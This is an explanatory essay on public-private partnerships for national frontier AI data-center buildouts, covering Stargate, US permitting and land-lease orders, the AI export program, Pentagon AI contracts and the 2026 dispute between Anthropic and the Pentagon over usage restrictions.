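# Public-private partnerships for national frontier AI buildouts

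## What a public-private AI buildout is, and how the arrangements differ

A public-private AI buildout is a joint effort by a government and private companies to build computing capacity for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The companies usually design, finance and run the data centers. The government's role ranges from approving a permit to owning the entire facility.

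"Public-private partnership" has an older and narrower meaning in public works than in AI policy. The World Bank's *PPP Reference Guide* (2021) defines it as a long-term contract to provide a public asset or service, under which the private party carries significant risk and management responsibility and earns according to its performance. That definition fits a toll road better than it fits most AI deals. A data center that a company builds for its own customers is hardly a public asset, and a government that buys shares in a chipmaker has no performance contract with the company. The World Bank acknowledges that no single definition is internationally accepted. In AI policy, people use the phrase for any arrangement in which a government and private firms share the funding, ownership, operation, control or risk of a project.

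### The data centers and their power

A frontier data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips, and its size is usually measured by the electricity those chips can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest operating site in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI compares this with the city of San Diego, at about 800 megawatts, which slightly overstates the campus's relative size because the campus figure is a maximum and the city figure is an average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, due in 2028, should reach about 2,263 megawatts.

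Epoch AI estimates all of these figures from satellite images, permits, company disclosures and sometimes visible cooling equipment. About 80 percent of the time, the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so second-ranked Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, may well be larger than the site ranked first. The figures exclude cooling and other overhead, which add another 20 to 40 percent at peak under Epoch AI's default multipliers.

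The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and companies spend tens of billions of dollars on such facilities, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Many developers also plan to build power plants for their sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) draws on more than 350 publicly announced campuses of over 100 megawatts. Developers of the largest, the multi-gigawatt AI campuses, intend to build and run their own off-grid energy supply, while others would combine grid power with smaller on-site generators. North America accounts for 80 percent of the power in the 2025 proposals. A proposal commits a developer to little, and Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started. But the power plans help explain why governments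 are involved, since a company needs permission to build a gigawatt of generation but not to order chips.

### What each side brings

Firms have the money for a buildout. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, up 84 percent in a year, and in the spring they forecast $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026, according to Motley Fool figures reported by Quartz (2026). By comparison, the US government had committed about $10 billion for equity stakes across all industries by February 2026, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. So cash is not the main thing these companies want from Washington. They also employ the engineers and own the models, and a government could not easily reproduce either.

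Governments have land, classified intelligence, purchasing power and authority over the grid, and they issue permits and make laws. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has backed data centers on federal land (ProPublica, *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*). Classified intelligence matters because AI companies expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal their models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that government cybersecurity agencies help the companies test their defenses against sophisticated attacks, and that the state share the cost of measures that mainly protect national security. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies disclose what AI systems they use internally in exchange for energy and protection.

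Law is potentially the strongest of these powers, but the US federal government has used it sparingly on frontier models. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development was Executive Order 14110, which required companies training large models to share their safety-test results. The order was no longer in force by the time the paper appeared. Where no statute entitles officials to inspect a model or stop a project, they depend much more on the rights they negotiated in the deal.

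### Five questions for any arrangement

Public-private arrangements differ in who pays, who owns the assets, who operates them, who can veto decisions, and who bears the losses. In an ordinary company, most of these roles fall to the owners or people they hired, but this often changes when a government joins in. For example, the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, but the US president can block certain plant closures there.

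The party that pays for construction may also differ from the one that bears later losses. If the chips age faster than expected or customers fail to appear, a government that contributed nothing at the outset may have to cover the losses because of a promise it made to lenders.

The veto question is about control rights, which are legally enforceable powers to approve, block, inspect, redirect or take over what a company does. A government can also influence a company without such rights. In late 2026 the board of the chip designer Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The government had no stake in Nvidia. Such pressure can be very effective, but it leaves no contract that a court could enforce or a later administration could inherit.

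### The contract and finance terms

Equity is part ownership of a company, with a claim on its profits and usually a vote. In 2025, for example, the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel's shares for $8.9 billion. The deal gave the government no board seat, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters.

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. It pays off only if the shares rise above that price, so a government can use one to claim part of a future gain without buying the shares today. CBS News reports that the US Department of Energy took warrants for 5 percent of the mining company Lithium Americas in exchange for deferring the company's loan payments.

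A golden share gives its holder special vetoes, whatever the share's economic value. The British government introduced the idea in the 1980s to keep some control over companies it had just privatized, according to *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025). The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company. According to media accounts that the law firm Cravath summarizes, the share cannot be sold and confers no economic benefit, but it gives the president a say over such matters as moving jobs abroad. The government got this veto without investing in US Steel, whereas it committed billions to Intel and took almost no say in the company.

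Indemnity is a promise by the government to cover a contractor's losses or liabilities. For example, if an accident at a state-owned plant injures the neighbors and they sue the operator, the government pays. A backstop is a similar promise to cover a private borrower's debts, and it can be explicit or implied. A bank that expects the government to rescue a data-center developer may charge it a lower interest rate even though no official has signed anything.

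A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee set in advance. Suppose the estimate is $100 million and the fee is $6 million. If the work costs $130 million and the government agrees to fund the overrun, it pays $136 million and the contractor still earns $6 million. *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2026), a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs US government purchasing, says this form suits research that requires an unknown amount of effort and that would otherwise be too risky for a contractor to accept. It also says the form gives the contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs."

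An anchor customer commits to buy a project's output in advance so that the project can get financing. For example, an agency that signs now for five years of computing time gives the developer a contract to show its lenders. Under NASA's *1812.7000 Anchor tenancy contracts*, the US government agrees to buy enough of a commercial space product to make the venture viable. NASA may sign for several years only if an appropriation authorizes it, so an agency's interest alone gives a lender limited assurance.

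### The models, from lightest to deepest state involvement

The table gives the typical answers, but actual deals combine elements from different rows. A single company may have a federal lease, a defense contract and a government shareholder at once.

| Model | Who pays? | Who owns the assets? | Who operates them? | Who can veto decisions? | Who bears the losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement and permits | Private investors | Firms, sometimes on leased public land | Firms | Government, only through permit and lease terms | Private investors and lenders, absent a backstop |
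| Purchase | Firms build; government pays for what it buys | Firms | Firms | Government, within the purchase contract | Firms, with committed sales as a cushion |
| Equity stake | Private investors and government | The company, with government as part-owner | Company management | Depends on the share terms | All shareholders, taxpayers included |
| Co-financed facility | Private lead investors plus public funds | Usually the private partners, sometimes jointly | Private partners | Public funders, through funding conditions | Private and public funders, as agreed |
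| State-guided fund | The state and outside investors, through the fund | Companies in which the fund holds shares | Those companies | The state, as fund sponsor and shareholder | The fund's investors, the state among them |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated plant | Government | Government | A private firm or university | Government, with broad rights to intervene | Mostly government |

Stargate is the $500 billion data-center program that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House in January 2025. It belongs in the first row because, according to OECD's *The Stargate Project* (2026), SoftBank is responsible for its finances and OpenAI for its operations. The European Union's AI gigafactories, large computing centers with private leadership and public co-finance, are the standard example of the fourth row. The UK's AI Growth Zones, where the government helps private developers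 with planning, grid access and energy prices, fall somewhere between the first and fourth rows. China's government guidance funds, which take equity in priority industries and seek outside capital alongside the state's, make up the fifth row.

Proposals can also extend one of these arrangements across borders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies invest jointly in a frontier computing cluster. The project would be modeled on the Joint Strike Fighter program, with one lead contractor and subcontractors from the participating countries.

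The arrangement in the last row has the most exact legal definition. The United States used it in the Manhattan Project and then in its national laboratories. It now takes the form of a management-and-operating contract, under which a company or university runs a government-owned or government-controlled site on the government's behalf. FAR's *Subpart 17.6* (2026) lists reasons for using government facilities: national defense, the needs of the agency's mission, or private firms' inability or unwillingness to use their own. The four largest spenders put $413 billion into capital projects in a year, so the unwillingness argument looks weak for frontier AI, and the case would have to rest on defense or mission. The regulation also calls for the work to be wholly or substantially separate from the contractor's other business. That is awkward for an AI company whose secret government model and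 commercial product might come from the same engineers and code.

The arrangements are ordered by how far the state is involved, which only loosely matches how much control it has. A demanding purchase contract could give officials more say over a model than the Intel shares give them over Intel. A government could also dominate the field without formally nationalizing any company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes how a state project that monopolized the necessary computing could amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else.

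### Which model is best, and why people disagree

Supporters of private builders think the capital and talent are already in the right hands, and that government helps most by clearing permits and land. Others prefer government purchasing, because a large customer can write security requirements into a contract and switch suppliers. Supporters of public stakes argue that taxpayers who support these companies should own part of the gains. This idea has support in both parties and in industry. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already weighing how they would use government stakes. Mint cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed proposing a 5 percent stake for the US government.

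Advocates of co-financing want computing capacity on their own territory that private investors might not build there without help. Supporters of state-guided funds want an investor that can wait for returns and steer a whole industry. Supporters of government ownership argue that a technology with such military importance should be under direct public authority. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AI with human-level generality.

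Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that government should stay out of the deals because it cannot regulate companies neutrally when it has a stake in one of them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that continued private development under light regulation and a US national project each carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They want governments to build the means to halt frontier development.

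Apart from that last objection, which is to the buildout itself, most of the disagreement is over three issues. One is contractor accountability. Owning a plant is worth little if only the contractor knows how to run it, and the FAR acknowledges that the government often has limited ability to replace a management-and-operating contractor. It therefore directs officials to secure broad rights of involvement before awarding a contract, and to review each contract at least every five years.

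The second dispute is over control. Even people who agree that somebody should hold a veto disagree about who that should be. The president holds the US Steel share and used it to appoint a Commerce Department official as a director (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Defenders of the arrangement see it as public oversight of an essential company. Cooley and colleagues see a precedent that would let the government's foreign-investment committee effectively nationalize almost any business with a conceivable link to national security.

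Democrats in Congress have asked what happens to taxpayers' money if the companies in the government's portfolio fail, CBS News reports. The answer depends partly on additionality, the extent to which public support causes investment that would not otherwise have happened. If a government takes on risk for a data center that the company would have built anyway, it relieves private investors of a possible loss without adding computing capacity.

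## The case for private builders with government clearing the way

Supporters of private building want the government to clear obstacles because expensive chips earn nothing during delays in getting a building or a power line. They also believe the United States is in a race with China and could lose it by moving too slowly. If private investors pay for a campus, they should also take the loss when it fails, which in principle leaves taxpayers with nothing at stake.

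The Trump administration adopted this argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, told reporters the goal was to win a global competition. *Trump reveals plan to win in AI* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2025) reports that officials wanted to remove "bureaucratic red tape" and speed up permits for data centers, chip factories and energy infrastructure. Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House science office, said the government could carry out the whole plan within a year.

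Some of the red tape came from state governments. The plan includes more than 90 federal actions, and one of them is to withhold funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, according to CBS News' *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI. Here's what it includes*. Clearing the way here therefore also means using federal money to press states into stepping aside.

### Stargate, from announcement to construction

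The heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate alongside President Trump on January 21, 2025. They said the new company would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The companies later put the goal at 10 gigawatts of capacity.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, and OpenAI led the venture. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, and MGX, a technology investor backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, were also initial investors. "Private capital" is therefore a slightly loose description, since some of the money came from a foreign government.

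OpenAI presented the project as a source of American jobs and a benefit to national security. The US government put in no money and took no shares. Trump offered to help with emergency declarations so that the companies could generate their own electricity. In return he got a very large announcement at the start of his term, but no official gained a board seat, a veto or a contract binding the companies to their figures.

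Six months after the announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that the joint company had not completed a single data-center deal and that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about where to build. That July, OpenAI separately agreed with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Since then, Stargate has mainly been a brand name for separate contracts that supply OpenAI with computing, including projects in the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates.

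The most careful public account of the US sites is Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published in April, which combines satellite images with company announcements and regulatory filings. Some developers count only the power for computing equipment, so Epoch AI converted their figures to total facility power, which includes cooling and lighting. In Shackelford County, Texas, for example, the developer reports 1.4 gigawatts for computing. Epoch AI estimates 2 gigawatts in total because summers there are hot and the site's closed-loop cooling uses more energy than evaporative cooling would.

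| Site | Developer | Planned capacity (GW) | Construction began | Expected completion | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | Q4 2026 | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site, type unknown |
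| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Under 0.3 | Q4 2025 | Unknown | Grid |

SoftBank will own the hardware at the Milam County and Lordstown sites, and Oracle will own it at the other five. Planned capacity across all seven sites is over 9 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak demand, but in April only Abilene was running.

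Epoch AI first estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were in use, which put the site's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, half of the planned total. Less than a week later, Epoch AI cut the figure to 0.3 gigawatts because a post by Oracle had implied that only 200 megawatts of computing was running on April 22, or about 0.3 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. The mistake is understandable because it is harder to tell from satellite images whether chips are running than whether a building is finished. A developer's delivery date doesn't show that chips are running either, since it marks only the day the tenant receives the building.

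That left Stargate with roughly 3 percent of its planned capacity 15 months after the White House event. Large data centers take a year or two to build, and six of the seven sites had been under construction for less than a year, so a low figure was to be expected. Epoch AI concluded that the partners still had time to finish by 2029. It expected Abilene to reach 0.6 gigawatts in late May and its full 1.2 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2026.

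By November, the two largest operating data centers in Epoch AI's ranking were outside Stargate. The ranking leaves out cooling, so Stargate's Abilene site could be complete and still fall below them. But the ranking suggests that a company can build at this scale without a president launching the project.

The choices at the sites also give some idea of which obstacles matter. At least three sites will burn gas in their own power plants because of long waits for a grid connection. At least six will use closed-loop cooling, which doesn't evaporate water, to address public worries about water use. Epoch AI expects these choices to save time and raise costs. So the builders are paying to get around the grid queue and some local opposition, neither of which a president can easily remove.

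### What the July 2025 order speeds up

Trump signed an executive order on permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on the day he released the AI Action Plan. A project qualifies for help if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, or if it protects national security. Almost any frontier data center would exceed the 100-megawatt threshold. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can each designate other projects. The order also covers the supply chain, including gas turbines, coal and nuclear equipment, chips and network switches.

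Most of the help comes from shortening federal reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, which can include granting a permit or a lease. An agency can skip the detailed study for a "categorical exclusion," a type of action that normally has no significant effect. The order directs officials to find existing exclusions that data centers could use and create new ones.

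The order also narrows what counts as a federal action. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, officials are to presume that the government lacks substantial control over the project, so the aid alone does not trigger a NEPA review. The presumption would apply to a $4.9 billion federal loan for a $10 billion campus. A federal permit or lease for the same campus could still require a review.

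Other provisions deal with delays at particular agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency is to revise rules under the clean air and water laws and identify polluted industrial land that developers could reuse. Wildlife officials are to consult once about common construction activities over the next ten years, which might otherwise have required a consultation for each project. A federal permitting council can put projects on a public dashboard with a schedule for each review, so developers can see which agency is late.

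These measures could save a developer months, especially one that needs an air permit for a gas plant. They don't affect zoning, and the order contains nothing about the queue for grid connections. A campus on private land that needs no federal permit or money didn't require NEPA review even before the order.

The order also goes well beyond removing obstacles by directing the Commerce Department to launch a program of financial support. That support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are commitments to buy a project's output. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), puts this support first. Such a program is hard to reconcile with the claim that taxpayers put up nothing. Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government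 guarantees for its data centers, but the order offers help to the whole industry, and other companies may be less reluctant to take it.

### Leasing federal nuclear land

The government's most tangible contribution is land. In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 of its sites as possible data center locations. Several date from the nuclear weapons program and have plenty of open space. Uranium enrichment used huge amounts of electricity, so the former enrichment plants at Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky, were built with high-capacity transmission lines that a developer would otherwise wait years for.

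At Portsmouth, SoftBank and the utility American Electric Power intend to develop 10 gigawatts, more than all seven Stargate sites combined. At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8-gigawatt project with a stated cost of $100 billion, or about $56 billion per gigawatt, which is fairly close to the $50 billion implied by Stargate's original figures. Developers can announce capacity before they have the legal right to build. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the developer Amentum, an engineering company that does much of its work for the government, was still negotiating its lease in July 2026.

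Leasing also lets the government set conditions, because it owns the land and can refuse to sign. President Biden tried to use this power in *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), an order issued on January 14, 2025, a week before he left office. It required the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites for frontier data centers, hold a public competition and choose winners by the end of June. Companies would own what they built, and the departments would include many terms in the leases.

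The security terms were the most unusual part. Tenants would have to follow government standards for physical, supply-chain and cyber security to protect model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model. They would also have to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations, so that officials could assess the national-security risks of models the companies trained or ran at the site.

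Tenants would report who had invested in the site and in the models, and the departments could limit any investor's role on security grounds. That would have mattered for a venture with a shareholder like MGX. Companies would also commit to give the government access to their models for national-security work, on terms at least as good as market rates.

Biden's order also required tenants to pay fair market value for the land and to cover the cost of environmental reviews, any new transmission lines and the eventual dismantling of the site. On this point Biden came closer than Trump to the principle that taxpayers should pay nothing.

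Trump's July order revoked Biden's about three weeks after the deadline for choosing winners. The new order still offers federal land, but it has no comparable list of lease terms and no requirements on model weights, model evaluations, investor reporting or government access to models. It calls for competitive leasing on military bases, subject to "security and force protection considerations," which protect the base and its mission. For Energy and Interior Department land, it directs officials to consult industry, and to consult the Commerce Department about which developers should receive the sites, but it doesn't mention a competition.

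The leases at Portsmouth and Paducah may still include security terms, since the Energy Department can negotiate them site by site, and nuclear sites have their own security rules. But under Biden's order, tenants would have known the minimum terms in advance, and the public could have checked a lease against them. The terms now depend on what each official asks for under Trump's order and how much the administration wants to announce the project.

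Supporters of the July order can reasonably reply that Biden's energy terms would have deterred some developers from using federal land. Tenants would have needed enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027. Gas plants would have qualified only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. The builders in Shackelford County and Doña Ana County chose on-site gas, so a developer with the same plans would probably have avoided federal land.

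The reply is weaker for the security terms. Guarding model weights and allowing evaluations cost money, but they don't obviously delay construction or the power supply. Trump could have dropped the clean-energy rule and kept the rest. A better argument against the security terms is that they would have bound only companies that chose federal land. A developer who disliked them could build on private land instead, and if Congress thinks model weights need protection, it could require this everywhere.

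### What an official endorsement is worth

Stargate got a presidential endorsement without a federal lease or grant. Such an endorsement may reassure lenders and suppliers, who can infer that the administration wants the project to succeed and will treat it favorably, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then moved that capacity elsewhere without needing the government's permission. The president's support didn't guarantee local support either. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Michigan project.

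On November 15, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen AI companies "national champions," including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them compete abroad with Chinese rivals. Reuters relayed the report in *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'* but could not immediately verify it. The companies could receive faster export licenses, support for overseas operations and access to federal financing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*, which cites a Commerce Department website.

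The next day the Commerce Department announced something similar to this plan, though it may not be the same one. It selected 33 groups of companies for its AI export program, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The department had received 78 applications by July, according to its International Trade Administration (2026). IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report, describes the list of champions as a separate plan that was still to come.

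The export program has published rules, so its value is easier to judge. Each group offers foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and US officials promote the packages abroad. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, the program's web page, promises "priority access to federal financing." The formal notice, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), promises much less. Officials will refer a group to federal lenders, who apply their own standards. The notice does not guarantee financing, an export license, any particular advocacy or a buyer. Officials may also support a rival company outside the program.

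Confusingly, the notice uses "National Champion Enterprises" for foreign firms. In exceptional cases, such a firm can supply the main hardware or the AI models in a package for its own country if US officials decide this serves the American national interest.

Faster licensing is probably the benefit with the most obvious cash value. On the day it announced the 33 groups, the Commerce Department also tightened its rules on advanced chips, according to IT之家. Exporters would now need licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for some overseas data centers that could supply large amounts of computing to companies in restricted countries. Faster licensing is worth more when more exports need licenses, so the government can make its endorsement valuable without spending anything, by controlling a permission that companies need.

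The government asks for fairly little in return. Applicants must disclose ownership and describe their security measures, and the rules exclude members from countries of concern. But they don't have to explain how they train their models domestically or give officials the right to inspect or stop that work. If the department wanted that right, it could make it a condition of the faster license, which would give companies a reason to agree.

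### Which projects needed the government

The flagship site at Abilene would almost certainly have gone ahead without White House support. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024, at least six months before the Stargate announcement and more than a year before the permitting order.

The other six sites began after the announcement, so federal support may have helped, but the general boom would explain the timing just as well. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, none of which was among Stargate's investors, also increased their capital spending sharply in 2025. When OpenAI dropped its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft teamed up with Crusoe on an adjacent 900-megawatt site. With demand that strong, a good location will probably find a tenant even without the president's praise.

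Supporters have a better case with power. Gas plants need air permits, and a faster permit could open a campus sooner even if the company would have built it eventually. A few months can be worth a lot when the chips cost tens of billions of dollars. But to show that the July order had this effect, supporters would need to compare permit times before and after it, and separate federal delays from those caused by states, utilities and turbine makers.

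Federal land is the government's clearest contribution, because nobody could build at Portsmouth or Paducah without the Energy Department's consent. Even so, offering it may affect where data centers are built more than how many are built. SoftBank and Brookfield could invest elsewhere, and the department gives them a large site with good power connections and a single landlord.

The government therefore has the most bargaining power when it has something scarce to offer and hasn't yet signed. A permit gives officials fairly narrow rights afterward. An environmental agency can enforce the emission limits in an air permit, and may be able to shut down a power plant that breaks them, but it can't use the permit to demand an evaluation of the AI model the plant powers. A lease can go much further, since a landlord can write in inspections, security standards and grounds for termination. Once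 both sides have signed, though, new conditions generally need the tenant's agreement or a new law.

Supporters of private building can reasonably answer that permits were never meant to govern AI models, and that Congress should pass a law if it wants inspections. But the administration used the same Action Plan to discourage states from regulating AI, and without a federal law, the terms of leases and purchases are among the few binding controls available.

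Executive orders are a poor substitute for signed leases because they are easier to undo. Biden's order lasted six months, and a later president could revoke Trump's just as quickly, ending the faster reviews developers are counting on. If the Energy Department had signed a lease on Biden's terms in the spring of 2025, the tenant would ordinarily still owe the government security measures and model evaluations.

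## The case for government as customer: defense contracts and national-laboratory partnerships

Supporters of government purchasing think the state can get frontier AI without building or owning any of it. Private investors pay for the data centers, and the government pays only for what it uses. Because several companies make frontier models, officials can compare them and drop a supplier that falls behind, which would be much harder if they relied on one state project. They can also write conditions into the contract.

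But suppliers can also set conditions. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went to court after Anthropic refused to drop two of its own.

### What the Pentagon buys, and on what terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements with the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement covered two years and up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government could spend much less than that maximum.

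Even the full $200 million would pay for only about four megawatts of data center capacity at the $50 billion per gigawatt that Stargate's original figures imply. The Pentagon was buying access to technology that companies had developed mainly for other customers, and was not an anchor customer whose order could finance a new campus.

The deals were "other transaction" agreements, which are binding but aren't legally procurement contracts, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation and many procurement statutes don't apply. Congress authorized them partly to attract companies that avoid government work because of the paperwork. If a prototype succeeds and the first award was competitive, the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without another competition. This saves time, but it weakens the claim that government purchasing keeps suppliers competing.

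Audit rights also differ. Under a large ordinary contract for something without a market price, a company may have to certify its cost data, follow federal accounting standards and give government auditors access to its records. Under an other transaction agreement, the two sides negotiate most of these terms. For prototype agreements above $5 million, the law generally still requires a clause that lets Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examine the company's records.

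Rights over data and software are negotiable too. In ordinary defense contracts, standard clauses give the government broader rights to technology it paid to develop than to technology a company developed with its own money. Other transactions have no such default. This difference is smaller for frontier models, because the companies paid for most of the development and would keep most of the rights even under the standard clauses. Under either type of agreement, officials have to negotiate for the right to inspect the training data or to keep using a model after the company withdraws it.

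On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause can't forbid any use the law allows. Suppliers can still compete on price and quality, but no longer by offering stricter or looser limits on military use.

### Models and machines at the national laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories also buy from the AI industry, but the government often supplies the computer. Usually the department pays for a laboratory's supercomputer, the laboratory runs it, and researchers apply for time on it. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to put its models on Venado, an existing supercomputer at Los Alamos, a nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The government controls the machine and decides who uses it.

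The department has also announced AI supercomputers with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and with AMD at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A partnership with a chip supplier can work differently from a purchase. For example, a vendor might provide $500 million of hardware while the laboratory provides the building, power and staff, with each side getting half of the computing time. The government would avoid a large appropriation, but its scientists could use the machine only half of the time, and the vendor may keep the hardware when the agreement ends. If the department bought the same machine outright, it would pay the full price and control all of the computing time. Judging such a partnership therefore requires knowing how the two sides divide the computing time and who owns the hardware at the end, as well as the deal's announced value.

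A laboratory that relies on a company's model also depends on that company's relations with the federal government. In early 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. The cause was a dispute over military contract terms that had nothing to do with the laboratories.

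### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic had been a trusted supplier. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Since March 2025 the military had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

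Those prohibitions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never find out about a violation, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

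On weapons, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes his statement that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making." He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

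Pentagon officials saw the prohibitions as a private veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander could hardly plan an operation around that call, though Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, makes a similar argument. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks the military can't tolerate uncertainty about a critical tool.

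The Pentagon has a good argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a military that depends on many suppliers can't easily follow a different rulebook for each. Its argument is weaker on surveillance, because a promise to obey the law doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint that the law had fallen behind.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude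 without restrictions.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

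Several agencies cut off access within hours or days. As the talks collapsed, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater."

The formal paperwork for the designation came after the announcement. It rested mainly on a four-page memo dated March 2, in which Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Michael also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

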